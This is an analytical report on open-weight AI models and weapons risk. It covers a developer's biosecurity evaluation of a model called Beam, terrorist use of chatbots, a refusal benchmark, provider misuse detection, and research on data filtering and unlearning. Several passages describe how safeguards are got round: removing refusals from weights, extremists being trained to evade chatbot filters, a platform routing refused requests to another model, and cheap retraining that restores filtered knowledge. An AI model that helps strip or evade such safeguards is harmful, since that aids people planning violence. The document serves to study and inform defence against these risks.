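The omission probably made little difference to the knowledge scores. Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced research problems, and excluding those refusals raises its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. On the other three tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers, so those scores are minimums. Specialised training is a bigger unknown, because it made gpt-oss more capable and the published results don't show how much it would improve Beam.

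### A trial with 20 novices

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background or postgraduate education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used another leading open model, without knowing which they had. They spent five hours writing a plan for a hypothetical biological weapons project, using only their assigned model. None did any laboratory work. An expert then marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, with 80% of the score for the criteria it met and 20% for how far it progressed in the right order.

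Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with the other model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the other group 6.6. Almost all of the difference came from one person in the other group who scored 56, without whom that group's average would have been 1.1. Reflection called this slight evidence that Beam is safer, acknowledged that the result wasn't statistically significant, and concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

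The trial can't support that last conclusion. Everyone used a model, so we can't tell how much either model helped. The low scores do suggest that most novices wouldn't get far in five hours. But a person planning mass violence could spend much longer, and the danger comes from the unusual person who succeeds, who isn't reflected in a median of zero. One high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate of high scores anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%. The person who scored 56 might have been exceptionally able or might have got exceptional help. The obvious first step in finding out which would have been to include a group with only the internet.

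Even Beam's apparent advantage may disappear if its refusals are removed. The participants used a version that still had its refusal training. The released version refuses 64.6% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, while the other model refuses 35.9% or less. If Beam's users scored lower because it refused more of their requests, Beam without refusals might help as much as the other model did. Reflection could have tested this by giving a third group a version without refusals.

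### What an immaterial addition means

Reflection concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and rated it Limited. The company's framework defines Limited as no material change in the threat compared with similar open models, so the rating uses a post-AI baseline.

The verdict is reasonable as a statement about one more model. Beam's knowledge scores were within or very close to the other models' range, and only one percentage point separated the five best models on the pathogen test. If Reflection had kept Beam to itself, anyone could still have downloaded a model with similar knowledge. Removing the refusals from all 13 models would probably do little to change this.

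The tests only count correct answers, so they don't measure how much computing power a model needs. Reflection advertises that Beam runs on a third to a quarter of the computing power that many comparable models need. This helps hospitals and universities, but it also makes the same ability cheaper for people who want to misuse it.

The larger problem is that Reflection only asked whether Beam stood out, so it would have reached the same verdict about Beam if all 13 models were harmless or if all 13 were dangerous. On the pathogen test, even the lowest-scoring model beat the expert reference by 17 percentage points. High scores don't show that the models are dangerous, since novices often fail to turn a model's knowledge into results, but they don't rule it out either, and the trial was too small to settle the question. Reflection also cites barriers to misuse outside the model, which its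 tests didn't measure.

The problem raised in the objection about small steps has now occurred. In August 2025, OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little to what DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already released. By November 2026, gpt-oss was part of the baseline against which Beam added little, and Beam can now be part of the baseline for the next release. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss against its own High threshold, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. Reflection's Limited rating has no such fixed reference point. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials could provide a fixed reference point if they include a group with access only to the internet.

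## What violent actors have done with AI so far

In trials, volunteers use a model that researchers give them, but real attackers choose their own tools. Police, researchers and AI companies have begun to work out which tools attackers choose and how they use them. Most of the evidence concerns hosted chatbots.

The most prominent figure comes from *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. By July 2026 the group had counted over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

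### What the case count measures

The words "operational assistant" seem to exclude propaganda, which has been extremist groups' main use of AI. But the definition doesn't require the AI to have made any difference. The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where somebody had used AI for help, and nobody has shown that the victims would have survived without it.

Cases reported in the press vary widely. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe an 18-year-old whom Austrian police arrested in Vienna in April 2025 on suspicion of planning attacks. Investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland the following month had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, which did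 not necessarily make the attack easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts that investigators in India allege a suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT. It is hard to say what the chatbot's answers, even if they were good, added to the videos.

The count of AI-assisted plots would also rise even if AI had no effect on violence, because attackers use common tools, such as phones and search engines, for the same reasons as everyone else. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks every year and the share who use chatbots grows from 5% to 40% as chatbots become common. The yearly number of AI-assisted plots would grow from five to 40, even though the total number of plots and deaths stayed the same.

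Knowing whether AI changed the outcome of an attack requires knowing what the attacker would have done without it. A controlled trial can estimate this with a comparison group, which an investigator studying a single attacker doesn't have. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI might give an attacker more information faster but was unlikely to make an attack more successful. Dass expects attackers to use AI more often, but doesn't expect AI to cause more attacks. Emily Klein of Moonshot, a company that works against online threats, sees no clear evidence that AI creates more terrorists, but thinks a chatbot can speed up someone's move towards violence by validating their grievances. If Klein is right, a model could increase the number of attempted attacks, an effect that no trial can measure.

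### An armed group that organised its use of AI

The best evidence of systematic use comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the resulting study, published in July 2026, found that members used AI before, during and after operations. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions had set up dedicated AI units, and that Islamic State had trained Boko Haram commanders to get past chatbots' safety filters.

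HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* points out that these findings contradict the common view that jihadists have been slow to take up AI. Interviews with insiders can uncover habits that never come up in court. They are weaker evidence that AI made operations more effective, because a former fighter may sincerely but mistakenly believe that a chatbot helped. Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial changed their minds over the weeks about how much AI was helping them. Still, a modest improvement matters more for a group that attacks often than for a teenager who may never act.

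The tools on Juelich's list are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These are popular chatbots that anyone can open on a phone, though some of the companies behind them also publish model weights.

### Whether anyone has used a stripped model

None of these accounts describes an attack in which the attacker used an open model whose refusals had been removed. In the closest case, researchers suspect that an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa's Sahel region already uses open-source AI models in its weapons work. Broekaert and Clarke say that more evidence is needed, and the suspicion doesn't include a claim that anyone had removed the models' refusals.

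The evidence of interest is clearer. Broekaert and Clarke searched an Islamic State supporters' chat server for mentions of open models in April 2026 and found one user recommending locally run chatbots because they don't send questions to a company that might report them. The same user had noticed that some of the models still refused to discuss bombs. Another user endorsed local models for privacy and had used one to write computer code. In the discussions of AI that the two researchers observed, serious ideas about operations were more common than signs that anybody had carried them out.

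The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring. Many of the cases came to light through chat logs, which a provider holds only when the model runs on its own computers. Police could still find a private model on a seized machine, but such cases would be easier to miss. Prosecutions also lag behind events, so a case that reaches court in late 2026 may concern what somebody did a year or two earlier, when open models were much weaker.

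Attackers may also have had little need so far for a model with its refusals removed, if a familiar chatbot answered most of their questions.

### The July 2026 benchmark

To measure how often models answer such questions, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on prompts based on real terrorist uses and graded almost 2,500 responses. Twenty-three were open-weight models and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were versions with refusals removed that other people had made and shared.

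The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. Software that searched only for refusal phrases would have counted these answers as safe. The two models with refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Those two models raise the average slightly. If every model received the same number of prompts and "complied" means anything other than a full refusal, the other 25 models answered about 39% of requests in some form, compared with the 43% that the overall figure implies. By that estimate, the stripped models answered more than twice the share of requests that the others did. Removing refusals could have a much larger or smaller effect on any particular model, because some of the ordinary models refused far more than others. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked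 safest. Open models were not consistently safer or less safe than closed ones.

Refusals also depended heavily on the reason the user gave and how notorious the weapon was, not just on the danger of the request. When the testers changed only the user's stated reason, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of questions about one notorious kind of weapon, but only about a third of questions about some less notorious kinds. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse mainly the questions they expected.

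### How the testers judged uplift

About a third of all responses (32%, according to DW) gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. Nearly all of that help must have come from the 43% of responses that weren't full refusals, so the testers judged roughly three-quarters of those responses useful. The other quarter complied without adding much.

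To make this judgement, the testers used an automated agent to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer. On CBRN questions they also considered whether the answer was accurate. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond the search results. Because the category includes explosives and one answer in the whole test was enough to count a model, the result does not show that all 15 gave such help with weapons of mass destruction.

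The comparison is more informative than a refusal rate alone, but it compares two texts, whereas RAND and OpenAI had compared people with and without a model. The laboratory trials later showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and a successful result. A text can contain more than a web search found and still not help the person who asked for it. It can also be wrong, and outside the CBRN questions the testers may have counted fluent mistakes as help.

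The difference between complying with a request and making the user more capable, known as uplift, matters most for models with refusals removed. The announcement of the results doesn't give separate uplift figures for the two models of this kind, so their answers could have been very helpful or confidently wrong.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a deliberately conservative floor because it asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. That reasoning is sound for how often models answer, since a persistent user would get more answers than someone who gave up after one refusal. It doesn't apply to real-world uplift, which could be lower than the grades suggest if users can't act on what they read.

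The sample for each model is also small. Almost 2,500 responses across 27 models is about 92 per model, or three to four for each type of misuse. That is enough to distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses almost nothing, but not to tell how well a given model handles a given type of misuse.

The organisation designed the test, paid for it and graded the answers. It also has some interest in striking results, because it wants developers to adopt its list of misuse types and offers to help them do so. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but deciding whether an answer gives "usable" help takes judgement. The headline figure would be more convincing if outside experts had graded the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

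### The sceptical case

Many terrorism researchers doubt that any of this will change the violence much. CSIS argues that terrorist groups tend to be conservative about technology because a failed method wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing a new one gives the authorities more chances to notice. Familiar methods already produce the fear terrorists want. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

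On this view, AI makes existing activities quicker and cheaper, and CSIS expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent as a result. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately affects the more likely ones, although small gains can add up over time.

Islamic State's own advice on AI gives little sign of technical sophistication. In June 2025 the magazine of its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted this as a mistake. The magazine's articles showed a shallow grasp of the technology and suggested using it to think of ideas for a modest-fashion business. Parts of them read as though a chatbot had written them.

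History also supports the sceptics. After the September 2001 attacks, Western leaders warned repeatedly that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would mount devastating cyberattacks. Neither happened on the scale the leaders feared. Terrorists mostly went on using guns, bombs, knives and vehicles, and the new technology they exploited best was social media.

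Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, suits them well. The user needs no account, and no company can read the conversations or cut off access. Hadley told DW that having a coach is different from having a manual. He concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but says that models make it faster and easier to find.

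Hadley's reply is a good answer to the view that terrorists are too conservative to use stripped models. The evidence so far still supports the sceptics on what terrorists prefer. By Juelich's account, Boko Haram's fighters used mainstream chatbots despite the obvious risk of surveillance. Running a model privately is also harder than it sounds, because the strongest open models are far too large for an ordinary computer. Somebody could offer one as an online service, but its users would have to trust whoever ran it and would lose some of the privacy that made it attractive.

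If providers of hosted chatbots get better at refusing and reporting dangerous requests, violent actors may come to prefer open-weight models that they can run privately. Those models will also become more capable each year, whatever the providers do.

### Rare catastrophes and common attacks

Nearly all the tests in earlier years concerned CBRN weapons, while the attacks the press has described used conventional ones. In "Overlooking the obvious", published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies have neglected the more likely danger of conventional attacks. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Brobst argues that knowledge, planning and logistics account for much of the difference between a bombing that kills a handful of people and one that kills more than a hundred.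 He wants companies to consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it could be.

The formula for extra harm given earlier (attempts × change in the chance of success × deaths per success) shows why the disagreement depends on how much a model raises the chance that a biological attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt conventional attacks, that a model raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and that each success kills ten people. The model then causes 20 extra deaths a year on average. Suppose also that one group a year attempts a biological attack that would kill a million people if it succeeded, and that the model raises its chance of success by one in 10,000. That adds 100 deaths a year on average, five times as many. But if the true increase is one in 100,000, it adds only ten, and the conventional attacks account for more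 of the extra deaths.

No trial could distinguish between those two probabilities. People who put CBRN first do so because the possible loss is so large, while those who put conventional attacks first rely on the record of past attacks, which by its nature contains few catastrophes. Expert opinion leans towards worry about biology. In a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. The survey measures concern and adds no new evidence about the risk itself.

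Open models also affect the risk of conventional attacks and biological weapons differently. A conventional attack doesn't require expert-level science, so an older or smaller model with its refusals removed may be able to help as much as any model could. New releases also add less risk, because these models are already available and much of the same information is on the internet. For biological weapons, the ability of the best models matters far more, so most of the added risk comes from the newest and strongest releases. A policy that worked well for one danger could therefore do almost nothing about the other.

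Companies have paid some attention to conventional weapons. Anthropic recently added classifiers to detect requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. But these, like its classifiers for biological weapons, work only on models that Anthropic hosts.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse the company found on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology, and Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind. The people involved were working scientists, several with links to state programmes, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for work with both peaceful and military uses, and says they don't show an imminent threat.

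One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was due to carry out the proposed research, which might have led to better vaccines but could also have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform through which dozens of life scientists were using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts and warned other AI developers and governments, but the operator was back within days.

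The platform's developer had also set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether that model was open or closed. If another company hosted it, that company could act on Anthropic's warning, but if the platform had been running a downloaded model, there would have been no second provider to warn.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on a virus with pandemic potential. All of these exchanges took place on Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers guarded the stronger ones. Anthropic read the exchanges and judged that most of the help had been clerical. Hardly anyone outside an AI company could estimate uplift in a real project this way, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its estimate.

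The classifiers did little to stop the users in the other three cases. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were professionals whose questions resembled ordinary medical research. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably detect such a user's intent, and that the company needs to know who its users are.

Anthropic could do all of this only because the models ran on its own service. The developer of an open model cannot monitor copies that other people run in the same way. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a China-based actor used Claude to write military targeting software while running a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic followed the software through 12 versions, but it reports little about the self-hosted model beyond the fact that the actor had connected it to the same software.

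A provider that detects a danger can still fail to deal with it. Before a mass shooting at a Canadian school in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but Broekaert and Clarke write that it failed to act on them appropriately. In July, DW reported that the province of British Columbia would sue the company for not reporting them. A hosted model at least gives its provider a chance to intervene. When someone runs a stripped model on a private computer, the warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a friend, an informant or a suspicious purchase.

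Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it sells closed models, so it benefits from a comparison that favours them. Readers also can't tell from the cases how common such work is. A separate 30-day search for activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Predictions about a first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and several co-authors examined how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Their paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. They describe the predictions as falsifiable.

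Predictions made in advance are useful in this debate because they are harder to reinterpret later. Without them, both sides can explain almost any event after it happens. One side can describe a small attack as an early warning, and the other can describe it as proof that AI changes little.

These predictions concern how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack will occur, so they can be tested only if one happens. Another year without one would neither support nor refute them, and the conventional attacks on record don't count. Even after a major attack, predictions about the AI behind it can be scored only if investigators establish which model the attackers used, whether someone had removed its refusals and what it contributed, and publish their findings. Public accounts of the attacks so far have rarely gone beyond naming the chatbot.

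## Attempts to build safeguards that survive release

A safeguard can survive a model's release only if it is built into the weights. Refusal training is built in this way, but removing the refusals leaves the model's dangerous knowledge intact. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to produce models that lack this knowledge. Such a model would answer questions about weapons badly even with its refusals removed.

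One way to build a safeguard that survives release is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. This should work better than removing the knowledge after pre-training, which is hard to do.

Another approach, which researchers call "unlearning", is to delete knowledge from a finished model. Developers often discover a dangerous ability only when they test the finished model, and unlearning would let them remove it without paying to train the model again.

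Developers can also try to make removed knowledge hard to restore, for example by simulating attempts to retrain the model and adjusting its weights so that those attempts make slow progress. The practical goal is to make recovery as hard as possible without damaging related useful skills. Nobody expects this to be unbreakable. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) points out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch.

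### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering training data. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed only in their training data and safeguards, so the researchers could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filtering.

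The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. In more lenient versions, a small classifier read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Even the version that needed the most computing power used less than 1% as much as training the model.

To measure the effect, the researchers used harmless questions on topics close to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard set without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest of the four answers, when blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

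On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34 to 37%. On the second test, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24 to 27%, about the same as guessing. The filtered models' average score on general tests was almost the same as the unfiltered model's.

These differences are modest because the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge either. The more important result is that the filtered models substantially resisted retraining on the material that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (single adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Casper and colleagues report that defences added after pre-training have lasted at most several hundred steps in independent tests, although the defences' inventors often report far more.

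Filtering also kept working after harmless retraining of the kind a company might do to adapt a model to its own work. The best competing defence quickly stopped working under the same retraining.

### Information from outside the model

A model trained on data that excludes a subject can still use information about that subject when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. This is a serious gap because many models can now search the web. One of the defences added after training stopped models from using such material and worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of defences withstood the researchers' toughest test.

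O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a document can also read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because novices in the 2025 written trial seem to have gained a lot from having models find and select information for them, and a novice may not understand a paper without an explanation.

Researchers don't know how well a filtered model would do that job. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would find fewer of the relevant documents.

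### Why filtering seemed to do nothing for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss seem to count against filtering training data as a safeguard. The company filtered out hazardous material before training and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI concluded that the filtering had produced no easy gains, though it saw a possible upside in that an adversary might not gain much by training the model on the removed data.

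The two results conflict less than they appear to. Halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter aimed to remove nearly everything on its topic. The comparison also involved two separately built models, so some other difference between them could have hidden a moderate effect. Model size may matter too, since gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so removing only part of the data may affect them less.

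The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, but it is a good reason to distrust a developer that merely says it filtered its data. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed.

### Finer filters and larger models

Later experiments tested whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. These were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a substitute for the knowledge to remove and biology for the related knowledge to keep.

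Their method removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. For example, an article about farming that mentions a disease in one sentence loses only that sentence. The largest model filtered this way handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both effects were greater in larger models. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

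A model can still learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. The models with finer filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The model with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making the model worse at medicine during pre-training. At regular intervals, they adjusted the weights to make medical text harder for it to predict. Restoring the lost ability took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone in their largest model, which had about a billion weights, and three times as much in their smallest. The side effects on general knowledge were small, though the models again lost some knowledge of biology.

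The twentyfold improvement meant withstanding only about 2 million tokens of retraining, or perhaps 15 to 20 novels, compared with about 100,000 tokens for filtering alone. The *Deep Ignorance* models had withstood up to 300 million. Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien's team tested whether it could answer questions. A model can pick up the style of a field before it learns the facts. A figure for how much retraining a safeguard withstands therefore means little without knowing how the testers defined recovery.

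### Filtering in models of proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically publish these models' weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by leaving viral proteins out of the training data.

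The filter made models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left them about as good with other proteins. This difference widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. But much of the effect came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection against the rest.

The filter's effect didn't last, either. Further training restored the lost performance for about $80 in computing, even on the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and between the two largest models it rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that trend continued, which nobody has shown, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000. That would deter a curious teenager but would be unlikely to deter an organised group.

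### Deleting knowledge afterwards

Deleting facts from a model would be more convenient than the other safeguards, but it may not work. Ai2, an American AI research institute, reports work showing that the more often a fact appeared in a model's training data, the harder it is to erase. Different ways of measuring success also give conflicting results about whether a fact is gone, and the results conflict more as models get larger.

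Reflection, Beam's developer, tested a range of existing deletion methods in a November 2026 study by Proud and Fram. It wanted one that would remove a chosen ability, withstand later tampering and leave related skills intact, but none did all three. The researchers used public models of up to 8 billion weights and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge: capital cities, the directors of invented films, and the programming language Perl.

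Some knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Two models that the researchers had trained to conceal geography refused all 159 questions, but when given several options they picked the right answer about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller model had supplied the options and its own top choice was right about as often across the full set. But after other methods, too, models could still recognise answers that they had become worse at producing.

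The researchers had a different problem when they tried to remove Perl without harming Python or Bash, two other programming languages, because programming skills overlap. When they altered the whole model, its Perl ability declined slowly and then collapsed, from solving 46% of problems to 11% within six steps, which made it hard to stop at the right moment. In a later set of five attempts, three damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five new attempts damaged Bash before removing enough Perl.

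Altering a small part of the model had milder side effects, which were acceptable in all five attempts. Each attempt removed the intended amount of Perl, but after very little retraining all five models had regained at least half of what they had lost.

The study also found that saving a model for release can weaken the deletion. Training uses more precise numbers than the files developers usually release, so saving a model rounds its weights. In two early tests, the measured effect of deletion was 2 to 7 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer who tests a model only before saving it could therefore publish one that has lost much of the deletion's effect.

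Proud and Fram tried four methods that first locate the knowledge in a model and then remove only that part, which should avoid damaging the rest of the model. None clearly beat less targeted editing. They concluded that deletion after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

That conclusion deserves some credence because it is inconvenient for a company that publishes weights. The same paper also claims, more conveniently for the company, that open models aren't yet capable enough to make removing abilities from the weights critical. That claim is much less certain, since the best open models have probably overtaken the closed ones for which Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025.

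### What stand-ins can't settle

Deletion might work better or worse on weapons projects than on capital cities, because capital cities are separate facts and a weapons project would need many kinds of knowledge, practical judgement and a long series of decisions. Proud and Fram plan to test whether breaking the links between the stages of a task does less harm than erasing individual facts that legitimate scientists also need.

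Filtering studies have a similar limit. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its models were far weaker than the best open models, even those of the same size. A larger model might learn a great deal from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English web pages. They found that filtering was more effective for larger models, but warn that this trend could reverse in very capable ones.

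Such a model might also combine harmless facts into dangerous knowledge if it reasons well enough, because basic chemistry and biology have to stay in its training data for it to be useful. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, lists this recombination among the field's open problems. Casper and colleagues likewise say that nobody can yet predict when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless data. Experiments on models with a few billion weights can't answer this, because those models are too weak to do the reasoning.

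### What a higher price buys

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable training data is available. *Deep Ignorance* itself acknowledges that anyone equipped to retrain a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more.

They are more hopeful that the data would be hard to get. The harmless questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and hazardous material might be harder to assemble. But they don't know how good the data would have to be, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting it would be much of an obstacle.

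A better argument for filtering than the price of computing is that far fewer people have a reason to put weapons-related biology back into a model than to remove its refusals. Many people want an unrestricted chatbot, most of them for harmless reasons, so somebody usually removes the refusals and shares the result. Restoring the biology well also takes some knowledge of the subject. A novice who downloads a model without refusals would then find that nobody had restored the biology. The weakness in this argument is that a single release could undo the filtering for everybody. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that publishes a model it has retrained for its own research.

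Any fixed barrier also weakens over time. To take invented figures, if a developer wants recovery to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years, and the cost of a given amount of retraining halves each year, recovery would have to cost $80,000 today, 800 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people currently lack the skill to retrain a language model, but AI systems that write and run code are likely to make that less of an obstacle. A model that reasons and searches well enough may not need retraining.

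Filtering one model's training data also does nothing about the unfiltered models that people can already download, so it is most useful for the strongest releases and when most leading developers do it.

On this evidence, filtering training data is worth doing, since it is cheap and probably delays the least skilled users. But it is a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous if the filtering failed. A developer that relies on filtering should also try to undo it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported retraining it as an attacker would before release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in research priorities from a Singapore conference, call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. They add that prevention alone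 isn't enough once weights are public, so they also want other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### The cost to legitimate biology

People who make vaccines and treat infections also need the knowledge that these methods remove. In tests, the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents, and their more lenient filters did almost as well.

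Better classifiers won't fully resolve the conflict between making a safeguard durable and keeping the model useful to scientists. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering training data lasts when it covers an entire scientific field but not when it covers a niche topic. A model can presumably infer a small amount of missing material from related material. If that is right, a developer that wants a durable safeguard has to filter out a good deal of ordinary biology that scientists use.

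A company that hosts its model can offer more than one version, and Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. The developer of an open model could publish the filtered weights and host a full version for verified scientists, but a hospital that has to run its own model would be left with the weaker one. Filtered models can use information in documents they are given, so the hospital could make up some of the difference by supplying the papers the model needs, but an attacker could do the same.

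## How governments have treated open releases, 2023 to 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general ban on publishing model weights. No technical safeguard yet reliably survives release, so a government worried about an open model has few options between allowing the release and preventing it. Governments have nearly always allowed it. In 2023 and 2024, American officials justified this by saying there was little evidence of added danger. By 2026, many of them were more worried that the most popular open models were Chinese.

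### Monitoring instead of restricting

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights. It focused on powerful models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. The definition was based on capability, so it included models even if their developers had added safeguards. The order didn't specify a baseline for judging how much easier a model made the task, such as an internet search or an earlier model.

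The order made developers of the very largest models report their safety tests to the government. It didn't restrict publication, but it did ask for a study. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on internet policy, began that work with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which invited public comments on the risks and benefits of open weights and on how to regulate them.

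In July 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* described three options: restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them while staying ready to act, or accept and promote openness. The agency chose monitoring. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

NTIA based its choice on marginal risk, a concept Kapoor and colleagues had set out earlier that year. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA looked at the risks specific to open weights and set aside the general risks of AI. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, correctly took the report to mean that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions, but NTIA also thought there wasn't enough to rule them out for good.

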